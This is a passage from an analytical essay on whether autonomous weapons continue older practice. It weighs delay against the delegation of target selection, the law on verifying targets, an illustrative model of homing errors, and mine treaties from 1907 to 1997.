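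A long delay and the delegation of target choice can each occur without the other. Early Tomahawks could fly for more than an hour with no way to recall them, but always to a point that people had chosen. If a ship's crew switches the Phalanx gun to automatic as missiles approach, it may fire within seconds at a missile that nobody on board has picked out.

Scharre and Horowitz base their 2015 paper on this difference, and CNAS, which published it, made the point to governments two months later. According to CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), armed forces had used fire-and-forget weapons for more than 70 years, and people cannot control such a weapon once they release it. But "with a few rare exceptions", humans still chose the specific targets, because they launched each missile at a particular one.

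The presentation separates three things that people tend to confuse: how closely a human supervises a machine, how intelligent the machine is, and which task it performs. CNAS considers the task the most important. A toaster and a mine are both very simple automatic devices, but they do very different jobs. A self-driving car may change lanes and even pick the route, but its passenger still picks the destination. A Tomahawk is like that car because a person chooses its target. An autonomous weapon is more like a taxi whose passenger has asked for any good restaurant, because it chooses the specific target itself, and even simple software can do that.

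People who hold this view do not object to delay as such. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the think tank CNAS told governments that human control requires enough information about the weapon, the targets and the situation to judge that an attack is lawful. It does not require watching the weapon in real time, which nobody does with many cruise missiles.

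If weapons that choose their own targets really are rare, the long record that defenders of autonomous weapons cite consists mostly of weapons that took effect after a delay, on targets people had chosen. Writing for Just Security in 2014, Scharre knew of only one weapon then in use, the Harpy, that loitered over a wide area to search for targets and attack them. Captor mines had earlier been left to select which submarine to attack, but two or three such weapons are a much weaker precedent than every shell and missile since 1914.

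The ICRC described the same difference in its May 2021 position. The user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target", nor the precise time or place of the strike. The strike depends on a target profile, which the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* calls a "generalized approximation of a type of target", so the profile can also fit things outside that type.

Older weapons can also leave the object, place or time of a strike unknown. A gun crew firing a barrage knows the place and the time, but not exactly what the shells will hit. People who lay a mine know the place, but not the time or the victim. The planners of a Tomahawk strike know the object, the place and, to within minutes, the time, even though the missile may fly for longer than the other weapons take to act. Delay itself therefore does not make any of these facts unknown. A Harpy's crew knows none of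 the three exactly.

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, draws a sharper contrast between cruise missiles and the Harpy. A human chain of command identifies, selects and approves a cruise missile's targets, whereas the last human decision about a Harpy is to launch it, "rather than a targeting judgment". That understates the crew's role, since choosing a type of radar and a region is also a judgment about targets, though a general one. The manufacturer disputed the description, telling Saxon in 2015 that a person always takes part in acquiring the target, but its own promotional material described a weapon that detects and attacks radars autonomously.

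### Fire, forget and find

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reports to the Security Council, coined the phrase "fire, forget and find" for this difference. It was describing an offensive that forces of the Tripoli government began in March 2020 against those of Khalifa Haftar. Uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition, hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel wrote that the users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

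A Javelin gunner finds a tank before firing and can then forget the missile. Harpoon's radar searches after launch, but for a ship that somebody has already found. In "fire, forget and find", the weapon is the first to find its target, and it does so after human involvement has ended. The word "find" therefore describes the delegation of that task to the weapon, while "forget" covers the delay and the loss of recall.

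The panel's evidence supports "forget" better than "find". If a munition needs no data link, its operator may be unable to redirect it, but that does not show what its software was programmed to detect, and early Tomahawks needed no data link either. The panel also wrote that uncrewed aircraft "or" autonomous weapons attacked the retreating forces, so the passage does not tie any one strike to a Kargu-2 that had found its own target. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* treats the passage as a clear sign that weapons in urgent need of regulation were coming into use. That is a fair reading of what the panel believed the munitions could do, but the passage is weaker evidence of what they did on a given day.

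### Intending one object, or whatever fits

Philosophers distinguish an intention about a particular thing, which they call *de re*, from an intention to affect something or other of a certain kind, which they call *de dicto*. Someone who wants to buy the house on the corner has a *de re* intention, and someone who wants to buy any house with a garden has a *de dicto* one.

Suppose a captain sees a rocket launcher under a bridge through a drone's camera and orders a strike on it. In the next valley, a major orders a strike on any rocket launcher there. Each valley also contains a second launcher of the same model, parked in a quarry, which neither officer has seen. In both valleys, the weapon destroys the launcher in the quarry. The major's strike has succeeded completely, but the captain's has gone wrong, even though it destroyed a lawful target of the right type, because it was meant for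 the launcher under the bridge.

The captain and the major can also go wrong in different ways. If the captain's missile hits the vehicle under the bridge and the vehicle turns out to be a crane lorry, the missile hit what the captain intended, but the captain misidentified it. An investigator can ask what the captain saw and whether it was reasonable to take the vehicle for a launcher. If the major's weapon hits a crane lorry, the major had no belief about that lorry, so there is no human judgment about it to examine. The investigator can still ask whether the order, the area and the target profile were reasonable.

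A crew can intend to hit a particular target even with poor information about it. A Harpoon crew may know its target only as a contact on another ship's radar, but that contact came from one particular ship, and if the missile hits a different one, the crew will agree that it hit the wrong ship. A Harpy crew, by contrast, would count any hostile radar in the region as a correct target.

None of this shows that the major did anything wrong. People often intend to act on whatever fits a description, as soldiers did in the barrages and reconnaissance by fire that Heller cites. Condemning the major, or at least asking more of the major than of the captain, requires a reason why somebody should judge each object before a weapon strikes it. Some critics find that reason in human dignity, and Sari finds one in the law.

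### Why people cannot finish verifying a target that nobody has found

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or order an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that whatever they are going to attack is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) asks when they must finish verifying this. Sari divides the duty into four parts. Attackers gather information, assess its reliability, decide the target's legal status and finally confirm that the object they have assessed is the one the weapon will strike. Sari calls this last part individuation.

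The argument depends on this last part. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the paper, Sari accepts that people can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives. But that decision does not establish whether the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual vehicle, because the treaty refers to the objectives that people are going to attack, and an ICRC draft of 1958 already required attackers to make sure those objectives were "duly identified". Norway's military manual requires forces planning to attack a person to locate "the right person".

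Sari also cites the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges looked at the status of the people targeted in each incident and refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. That ruling is awkward for Heller, whose examples rely on a presumption that anything soldiers hit in the area they fire on is a legitimate target.

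If a human picks the object, people can complete all four parts before launch. The planners of a strike on a hangar can photograph, assess and classify that particular hangar, then give the missile the hangar's coordinates. If the weapon will find its own target, the planners have no particular object to examine before launch. Officers can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and engineers can build a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. But nobody can confirm that a given radar is one of them until the weapon detects it, and by then only the weapon is examining it.

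| Part of the duty | Cruise missile aimed at a chosen hangar | Harpy sent to a region |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | People, before launch | People before launch, then the weapon's receiver |
| Assess its reliability | People, before launch | People set the required match; the weapon applies it |
| Decide legal status | People, before launch | People, for the whole category, before launch |
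| Confirm that this object is the target | People, before launch | The weapon, in flight |

A long flight can make a finished verification out of date. Sari reads the duty to verify targets as continuing until the attack itself, and points to the British manual, which tells commanders to keep reviewing their target lists because an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. When the choice of target is delegated to the weapon, people launch it before verification is finished. Better intelligence or a faster missile can reduce the risk of outdated verification, but neither gives people a specific target to verify before launch.

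Sari considers the Harpy a fairly mild case because it recognises a radar by its hostile emissions, which also place the radar in the target category, and attacks at once. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, can compare camera images with visual features its software has learned. A pilot normally assigns each bomb a particular target, but Sari imagines sending one to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns. The bomb would then use the learned features as a proxy for the facts that matter legally, so it could mistake another vehicle for a gun. It would also have to rank the vehicles it found and track the one it selected until impact.

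Expected civilian harm depends on where the target is and what surrounds it, so Sari argues that attackers cannot complete the proportionality assessment before there is a target. The weapon could then send its findings back to a person, but this would slow the attack and may defeat the purpose of using the weapon. It could make the assessment itself, but Sari considers current systems too crude for that. Or it could break off whenever it detected a risk to civilians or their property, but then it might seldom be able to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher treat the order that sends the weapon out as the decisive point, but if Sari is right, much of the legal assessment comes after that order.

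The ICRC disagrees about the timing. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. The ICRC reasons that humans have to make the legal assessments, and by definition they take no part in selecting or engaging a target after activation. Users must therefore make sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Sari answers that nobody can classify an object before a person or machine has found it. Sari also notes that the ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. If the attack starts at activation, only the machine may be able to do that.

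The ICRC's method can work where people know the area very well. If officers have checked every radar in a region and found them all to be military, they have in effect verified whichever one the Harpy hits, although they cannot say which it will be. But this is close to picking out a group of targets by hand, and it fails if another radar arrives after the check. This is probably one reason the ICRC combines its position with strict limits on where and for how long people may use such weapons.

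Sari does not conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. The treaty places the duty on people, but in Sari's reading it does not require them to carry out every part themselves. A machine may do the last part if it can meet the standard the law requires of its users. If humans could verify the target more reliably, and nothing else were at stake, "everything feasible" would require them to take part. But if their involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage disappeared, Sari would allow them to delegate all four parts to a capable enough system.

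Sari also objects that the opposite view would make every use of an autonomous weapon unlawful, because it requires humans to make every legal determination before launch, and they cannot make the last one by then. A few scholars accept that result, but the ICRC and most states do not.

This also weakens the objection to Sari that a strict duty to verify the actual target would outlaw the Captor mine. Under Sari's reading, the mine's users could leave the last step of verification to its sensors, if they could distinguish an enemy submarine from other vessels well enough. Unobserved artillery fire is harder to reconcile with such a duty, because a shell has no sensor to complete the verification.

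Sari's argument damages the precedent argument but doesn't make a case for a ban. The remaining question is whether a particular machine can confirm its target well enough in a particular place. We can't judge this from the Tomahawk's record, because the missile never had to distinguish a launcher from a civilian van.

### Homing missiles also settle which object they hit

A serious objection is that existing weapons already select among targets. If several ships are in front of a Harpoon's radar, the missile's electronics determine which one it hits, and two SMArt submunitions determine which two tanks in a group they destroy. If this is delegation, it is about as old as homing, and armed forces accepted it long ago.

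The objection became stronger as missiles improved. Markoff (2014) described a test off southern California in which a B-1 bomber launched an experimental missile. The bomber's crew directed the missile at first, but halfway through its flight it broke off communication. With no human oversight, it selected one of three ships and hit it, an unmanned 260-foot freighter. This was delegation in the critics' sense if the people running the test would have accepted a hit on any of the three ships, because the software then chose the target. If they wanted the missile to hit that particular freighter, the software had to recognise a ship they had already chosen.

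The usual reply is that the crew controls the outcome by choosing where and when to fire. CNAS told the Geneva talks that homing missiles generally have a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter, so they can attack only what is near the point their crews send them to. In a 2025 paper that Sari quotes, the United States wrote that an operator "generally" fires a lock-on-after-launch missile when expecting it to find the intended target. Lipton (2023) reported that Scharre had compared such a weapon to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", a case in which the officer chooses whom the dog chases.

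This reply holds when only the intended ship is inside the acquisition basket. The radar must still detect the ship, but it has nothing else to lock on to. The reply also holds for a convoy of twelve military trucks alone on a desert road. Someone has verified the whole group, so the munition's selection of two trucks cannot make a lawful attack unlawful. That is why Scharre and Horowitz count a specific group as a specific target. Under the definitions in the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a semi-autonomous weapon may likewise engage "specific groups of targets" that a human has decided on.

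This argument fails when the munition can also reach something outside the intended group. Suppose a civilian driving a truck of the same model joins the road behind a convoy of twelve military trucks. The officer who ordered the strike did not intend to attack the civilian's truck, but the munition's sensors detect only a truck's shape and heat. If the officer had good reason to think the road was otherwise empty, he has still chosen a specific group and made an understandable mistake. If he did not know what was on the road, he has delegated more than the choice among military trucks, even if the munition was the same.

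"Group" can also be used so loosely that it means no more than a description. Twelve trucks that a drone has followed since dawn are a specific group. "All the armoured vehicles in the valley" may be one too, if somebody has found and counted them. Otherwise the phrase describes a category, and the commander is in the same position as the major who ordered a strike on any launcher.

People who accept the distinction between delay and delegation still disagree about how to classify some older weapons. Scharre and Horowitz treat sensor-fuzed munitions as weapons aimed at a group that a human has chosen. The ICRC counts these munitions and mines as autonomous weapons, but excludes weapons that merely lock on to targets defined in advance. Sari also excludes mines, because they typically react to whatever sets them off without applying criteria or choosing between objects. This reasoning fits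 a mine that explodes under any vehicle, but not the Captor mine, which checks sounds against stored signatures.

Saxon thinks that semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons are becoming so hard to tell apart that the line between them is turning into "a distinction without a difference". That may be true of a weapon considered apart from its use. Sari acknowledges that a homing missile moves towards the autonomous category if its crew widens the settings so that its seeker can lock on to any member of a class within a search area. The same missile can therefore carry out a human's choice of target in one launch and select the target itself in another, depending on what its crew knew and how broadly they set its search.

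## The case that the difference is one of degree

A missile crew can widen the search settings step by step until the seeker accepts any ship in the area, and it is hard to say at which step the crew stops choosing the target. Some writers conclude that no such step exists and that autonomy, a little like height, is a matter of degree.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, describes autonomy as a spectrum and notes that there is no accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes a definition that leaves the level of autonomy open, covering a weapon "with autonomy of level n" that can select and engage targets once activated. Supervision also seems to be a matter of degree. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, discusses a sentry gun that fires by itself at anything moving in its zone. The entry classes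 the gun as fully autonomous, even though a commander can switch it off, because once activated it selects and engages targets on its own. But it describes the difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons as generally "one of degree, rather than kind".

### Five scales

Weapons that find their own targets differ in at least five ways: how long they operate, how large an area they cover, what type of target they attack, how cluttered their surroundings are, and what chance people have of recalling them. In April 2016, the ICRC told governments that some missiles and torpedoes "have more freedom of action in time and/or space, and therefore greater autonomy". Its examples were loitering munitions and torpedoes that wait in capsules underwater. By this reasoning, carrying more fuel can make a weapon more autonomous even if its software stays the same.

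The same ICRC paper compares two extreme cases. A missile-defence gun stays in one place, runs for a short time and does one job against one kind of target in uncluttered surroundings. Lawyers may find the gun predictable enough for its operator to answer for the results. They may reach a very different conclusion about a mobile weapon that roams widely for a long time in cluttered surroundings, seeking several kinds of target.

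Those two weapons are far apart on every scale, but most real weapons rank high on some scales and low on others. A Captor mine may wait for weeks, much longer than a Harpy can fly, but it stays in one spot and attacks only submarines. Harpy covers a whole region, where radars may be close to homes. Captor is more autonomous in time and Harpy in space, so neither is simply the more autonomous weapon.

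Heather Roff, whose survey of missiles and bombs also appeared in the ICRC's 2016 meeting report, divided the software side into three scales. Self-mobility is the ability to move and navigate without help. Self-direction is the ability to identify targets and tell them apart, and self-determination includes the ability to set goals. A land-attack Tomahawk has high self-mobility but hardly any self-direction, because planners have already fixed its aim point. Roff found no weapon in service that could set its own goal or mission.

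For nearly all the data, however, Roff recorded only whether a weapon had a given ability, as a one or a zero. A missile that could match an object to its target library and then fire got a one, and so did a close-in defensive gun. This scoring avoided a dispute over the words "automatic" and "autonomous", but it also gave very different weapons the same score. Roff described the historical trend as movement along "several continua". Homing and navigation advanced from the 1960s, and target identification and ranking followed in the 1970s and 1980s.

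Roff also expected autonomous weapons to emerge from combinations of older weapons. An armed force might create one by linking uncrewed aircraft, ships and loitering munitions, none of which is an autonomous weapon by itself. A commander would choose the battlespace, and the linked machines would select the targets within it. Whether the combined system counts as an autonomous weapon would depend on the number of machines, the space they cover and how long they can operate.

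The ability to recall a weapon is also a matter of degree. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, points out that an operator's decision sent by radio may take effect within milliseconds or only after minutes. The longer the delay, the less direct the control. An enemy may also jam the link for part of the flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) uses the phrase "last mile" autonomy for weapons that take over some functions when direct control fails or becomes unreliable. Such a weapon may be under close human control for most of its flight and under none at the end.

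### How the scales affect one another

In June 2019, participants at a SIPRI and ICRC workshop in Stockholm worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, varying the surroundings, the target profile, the sensors, the communication links and the weapon's ability to loiter. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that no single combination of limits suits every case. They sorted the possible limits into three kinds, covering the weapon's settings, its surroundings and its human supervision, and expected most attacks to need all three.

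A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area and a reliable way to shut itself down. If an enemy can jam the link to the weapon, its users have to rely more on limits they set before launch. A weapon may also need little supervision while it travels to the target area and much more once it is armed and searching.

The type of target affects how much the other scales matter. Boulanin and colleagues accept that people activating a weapon may sometimes assume that everything matching its target profile will be a military objective. This is reasonable for incoming missiles or naval vessels, which are military by nature, but not for a bridge, which may stop being a military objective while the weapon is active. The assumption is even harder to justify for people, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect weapons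 aimed at people to need close human supervision, or direct human control, in all circumstances.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. They come from a simple model and do not describe the performance of any real missile.

A moving target, such as a ship under attack by Harpoon, can be anywhere in an area of π(*vt*)² if it travels at speed *v* in an unknown direction for time *t*. For a vehicle at 30 km/h and a 60-second shell flight, that area is about 0.8 square kilometres. For a ship at 30 knots and a 30-minute missile flight, it is about 2,420 square kilometres. The anti-ship Tomahawk, which the U.S. Navy later withdrew, took roughly half an hour to fly its full range.

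A building does not move, so a longer missile flight adds no uncertainty about its location. The delay can only make the planners' other information about the building out of date, such as who is inside and what they use it for.

If the target has moved, an ordinary shell will probably miss because it lands where the crew aimed it. A homing missile keeps searching and may find something else. The risk therefore depends on how many other objects in the area the seeker would accept as targets.

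Suppose other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 500 square kilometres, so that the area contains about 4.85 of them on average. Assume that the seeker covers the whole area, always accepts the intended ship, and picks at random among the ships it accepts. Let *m* be the expected number of other ships it accepts.

If the seeker accepts *k* other ships, the intended ship is one of *k* + 1 candidates, so the chance of hitting it is 1/(*k* + 1). The number *k* varies from one attack to the next. For ships scattered at random, the probability of any particular *k* is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, known as the Poisson distribution. Averaging 1/(*k* + 1) over all values of *k* gives the overall chance of a correct hit:

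(1 − e⁻ᵐ) / *m*

A seeker that accepts every ship has an *m* of 4.85 and hits the wrong one about 80% of the time. If it wrongly accepts only 5% of the other ships, *m* falls to 0.24 and the error rate to about 11%. The table also includes a nine-minute flight, about as long as an early Harpoon's at full range, and a busier sea.

| Flight time | Other ships | Share of other ships the seeker accepts | *m* | Chance of hitting the wrong ship |
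|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 per 500 sq km | All | 0.44 | 19% |
| 9 minutes | 1 per 500 sq km | 5% | 0.02 | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 1 per 500 sq km | All | 4.85 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 1 per 500 sq km | 5% | 0.24 | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 1 per 50 sq km | 5% | 2.42 | 62% |

A better seeker can make up for a longer flight. After 30 minutes, the seeker that accepts 5% of other ships still does better than the undiscriminating one after nine minutes. Since *m* grows with the square of the time, a seeker that accepts a twentieth as many other ships can fly about 4.5 times as long (the square root of 20) at the same risk. But heavier traffic can cancel the improvement, and with ten times as many ships around, the better seeker is wrong more often than not.

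The seeker does not malfunction in any of these cases. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular situation). The model assumes that the undiscriminating seeker is perfectly reliable, yet after half an hour it hits the wrong ship four times out of five, a problem that tests on an empty range would not reveal.

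Real crews usually do better than the model. They often know a ship's course, which shrinks the area, and they can limit the missile's search to part of it. Some seekers rank what they find instead of picking at random. But ships gather in lanes and near ports, so traffic around a target may be denser than the average. A wrong ship may also be another enemy warship, so the percentages are not estimates of civilian harm.

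In the model, *m* is the product of the area, the density of traffic and the share of bystanders accepted. If each is ten times what people have accepted before, *m* is a thousand times as large. Suppose a navy has accepted one weapon that searches a wide area of empty sea, and another that searches busy water but only within a few hundred metres. That does not mean it has accepted a weapon that searches a wide area of busy water, even though each feature has a precedent. If the differences are all of degree, an old weapon is a good precedent only for weapons close to it on every scale.

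### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

A large enough difference in quantity can change how people use a weapon. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and Harpy for at least 2.7 hours. Suppose, again for illustration, that an enemy radar transmits in short bursts at random moments, once every two hours on average. HARM would then have about a 4% chance of being in the air during a burst, and Harpy about 74%.

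Few commanders would fire an expensive missile on a 4% chance that a target will appear, but many might on a 74% chance. Longer flight time can raise the chance smoothly from one figure to the other, and at some point it becomes worthwhile to launch a weapon with no particular radar in mind. Although the weapons differ in degree, a crew that fires in case a radar appears is doing a different kind of thing from one that fires at a particular radar.

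The change does not have to happen at the same point for every commander. A cheaper weapon or a more valuable radar would make it worth launching with a smaller chance of success. This may be why the line is easier to see in how people use a weapon than in its specifications.

### What a vague boundary proves

Someone could use the scales to argue for accepting almost any weapon. A one-minute flight is acceptable, and adding one second never makes an acceptable weapon unacceptable. If that step is repeated often enough, a weapon that hunts for a month seems acceptable too.

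Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing all of them does. The reasoning about weapons has the same fault, and it also works in reverse. One can start with a month-long hunt through a city, which most people would reject, and shorten it one second at a time. If no single second matters, a one-minute shell flight is also unacceptable. The two arguments have the same form but contradict each other, so that form of argument cannot be sound.

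MacIntosh may be right that a strike delayed by seconds and one delayed by years differ only in degree, but it doesn't follow that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. A boundary can exist even if it is vague. Nobody can name the second at which dusk becomes night, but day and night are still different.

The laws of war already contain vague boundaries. Expected harm to civilians must not be "excessive", and no treaty defines that with a number. Officers still have to apply the rule, and some attacks plainly violate it.

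At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, participants disagreed about whether autonomy was a yes-or-no property or a sliding scale. One participant argued that states would need a narrower definition than the ICRC's before they could agree on regulation. The ICRC explained that it had based its definition on the role of the human rather than on the "degree of autonomy". It can still speak of greater and lesser autonomy, because the definition determines which weapons need examining, while scales of autonomy help people judge how tightly to restrict each one.

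### How to set a threshold

The law can set a precise limit even where risk increases gradually. A car at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a town still needs a speed limit, and 50 may be a sensible one. Drivers and police can apply it without having to assess the danger on every street. States could similarly set a maximum operating time for autonomous weapons, and Brazil and Ireland have made proposals about time.

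The worked example suggests why a single time limit would not suit every weapon. Suppose a state would tolerate a 5% chance of hitting the wrong ship. For small values of *m*, the chance of error is roughly *m*/2, so *m* can be at most about 0.1. With the better seeker and one other ship per 500 square kilometres, the missile could fly for just under 20 minutes. With ten times the traffic, the limit would be about six minutes. With the seeker that accepts everything, it would be a little over four minutes, even in the emptier sea. A fixed limit of ten minutes would be too strict in the first case and too lax in the other two.

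Someone must also decide what risk a state should tolerate before the calculation can produce a limit. A 5% error rate might be acceptable where all the other ships are enemy warships, but outrageous where they are ferries.

Boulanin and colleagues set the threshold in words rather than as a number. They say users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must have an effective influence on how it functions in that attack. This standard can be applied to different seas, seasons and seekers, but it leaves more room for argument than a number does, because a commander in a hurry may accept less evidence as reasonable certainty than an investigator would.

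Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, combine a scale with a default rule. Their scale has five levels of human control:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can stop it.
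5. A program selects and attacks with no human part after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the first two levels for every weapon unless states had agreed on an exception. Each exception would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, states might allow the fourth level for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles. Loitering, learning and swarming would generally count in favour of the first two levels, because they make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

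This deals with vagueness by putting the burden on whoever wants less control. If people disagree about whether a weapon's search is too long or its surroundings too cluttered, the stricter level applies. States with large arsenals may dislike that, since it would put many weapons under strict control until other governments agreed to an exception.

The levels can blur in practice. Boulanin and colleagues use a similar scale, which builds on earlier work by Amoroso and others, and warn that approval may become a formality. An operator who accepts every target the program suggests is nominally at the third level, but the weapon in effect selects its own targets. The operator's position in the diagram is therefore a poor guide to human control unless the operator has the time and information to refuse.

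Amoroso and Tamburrini would exclude the fifth level, except where limits on space and time are so severe that people can reliably trace the targeting decision back to a human. One of their examples is a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of enemy tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but a human has chosen the whole line, so Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as the first level. They are much less comfortable with Brimstone, a British missile, when it searches a "kill box", an area its operator has marked out. The operator must believe there are targets in the box, since otherwise the missile would be wasted, but may not have picked out any of them.

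### What no number of minutes can change

Critics of the degree view can accept this arithmetic and still say that it measures the wrong thing, because the length of a delay does not determine whether a person chose the target. If a Tomahawk took ten hours longer to reach a hangar, the planners' information would be older, but the hangar would still be the building they chose. An automatic Phalanx gun fires at missiles that nobody has picked out, and making it faster would not change that.

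Some long-flying weapons support this objection. TARES, a loitering munition with a range of 200 km, could fly for four hours, longer than the minimum of 2.7 hours that Scharre and Horowitz give for Harpy. Yet Roff described it as keeping a human in the loop for selecting and attacking targets.

Despite its attention to scales, the SIPRI and ICRC report also supports the objection. Boulanin and colleagues write that the uncertainty about who or what an autonomous weapon will attack, and when and where, is "fundamentally different" from the uncertainty in using other weapons. With other weapons, the user chooses the specific target, time and place, even if the confusion of battle upsets the plan. In their account, autonomy itself creates the uncertainty, and longer times and larger areas generally increase it.

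The worked example depends on the same difference. A "wrong ship" is any ship other than the one the crew intended, so the calculation needs an intended ship. If a crew sends a missile to attack any warship in the area, every warship is a correct target and the formula no longer applies, even if the missile, the flight time and the sea are the same.

Defenders of the degree view can fairly reply that a choice may lose its effect gradually. In the 80% case, the seeker accepts every ship and picks one at random, so the intended ship is no more likely to be hit than any other in the area. The crew did choose a ship, but their choice affected only which patch of sea the missile searched. It makes no difference to the sailors on the other ships that the crew had a particular target in mind.

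The objection is therefore right about what the crew decided, and the reply is right about how much that decision controlled. A commander can be credited with choosing a specific target only if they picked one out and had good reason to expect the weapon to hit it rather than another. A longer flight cannot change whether the commander picked out a target. But the strength of the reason to expect a hit on that target is a matter of degree, and over a busy sea it can become too weak within minutes.

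## The case that the precedents count against autonomy

Some critics of autonomous weapons agree that these weapons continue an old practice, but argue that its history counts against autonomy. In their view, governments have long seen a danger in weapons that go on acting after their users lose control of them. Governments restricted some of these weapons by treaty and replaced others with weapons they could control for longer. Where they did neither, human control over the use of force gradually weakened. The critics conclude that anyone who cites mines and missiles as precedents should accept the restrictions as part of the precedent.

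Treaties are the best evidence for this view. Procurement decisions are harder to interpret, because armed forces give up weapons for many reasons, few of which concern who chooses the target.

### Mines and torpedoes in 1907

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking fishing boats and merchant ships after the fighting ended. In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed on a convention about automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. In the text that the US State Department published, the delegates accepted that they could not forbid these mines altogether, so they set conditions:

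- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The first condition allows a weapon to stay dangerous for at most one hour after it can no longer be recalled. So governments set a time limit on weapons outside human control more than a century before the debate about autonomous weapons. Navies also had to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. Once a navy stopped watching a minefield, it had to announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed.

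The torpedo rule addresses torpedoes that miss, which the delegates worried might float about as uncharted mines. It does not limit the time a torpedo takes to reach its target. A torpedo of 1907 ran straight ahead with nobody controlling it, and the delegates allowed that.

This rule is harder to apply to a homing torpedo that turns back for a second attempt. If its mark is the ship the commander saw, it has missed once it loses that ship and follows another. But if its mark is any ship that fits a description, it has not missed until its battery runs out. In 1907 a person always chose the mark, so the drafters could write "missed their mark" without explaining it.

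The convention was weak in practice. It applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it, and a navy without suitable mines had only to convert its stock "as soon as possible". The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, and that it effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact, though it concludes that the convention shaped customary law on sea mines. Captor, an American mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine by sound, was the old weapon most like an autonomous one. It was not a contact mine either, so it falls outside the convention, which is the oldest treaty that this argument relies on.

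### From recording landmines to banning them

On land, governments tightened the rules in three steps over 17 years. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricted remotely delivered mines, which guns or aircraft scatter from a distance. The text in the ICRC's treaty database allows them only in an area that is a military objective or contains one. In addition, either the user must be able to record the mines' locations accurately, or each mine must have a mechanism that makes it harmless when it is no longer likely to serve its purpose. An army that could record the locations accurately could therefore leave the mines active indefinitely.

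Governments amended the protocol in 1996 and set failure limits for scattered anti-personnel mines. Under the new version, which GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* reprints, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand of all those scattered still works after 120 days. If the full 10% remain and none destroys itself later, the backup may fail in at most 1% of them.

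Armies could still lay longer-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand if they marked and fenced the area, had soldiers monitor it and cleared it before leaving. For mines that throw fragments in one direction, they could skip the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them stayed close by and soldiers kept civilians out. The rules thus required either that soldiers watch a mine or that it soon stop working by itself.

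For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". It does not cover anti-ship mines at sea, so Captor is outside this treaty too. Governments could postpone some requirements for older mines by up to nine years. The United Nations lists 107 parties to the amended protocol.

*CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that the 1996 conference could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines. A large group of states then negotiated one outside that forum, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It prohibits mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact. Members must also clear the mined areas they control within ten years, according to the text the National Academies reprinted.

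The 1997 treaty supports the critics better than the earlier rules do. It bans anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off, but not a charge that a soldier detonates on seeing the enemy, even if the explosive is the same. The ban covers even mines that would destroy themselves within hours, so a short time lag did not satisfy the treaty's members. The United States, which had invested in self-destructing mines, never joined.

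A more practical explanation for that strictness is that inspectors can check a complete ban more easily than a rule about timers, and timers sometimes fail. Governments could have voted for the ban without holding any general view about machines that react to people. Some have since changed their minds about mines, with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moving to leave the treaty in 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

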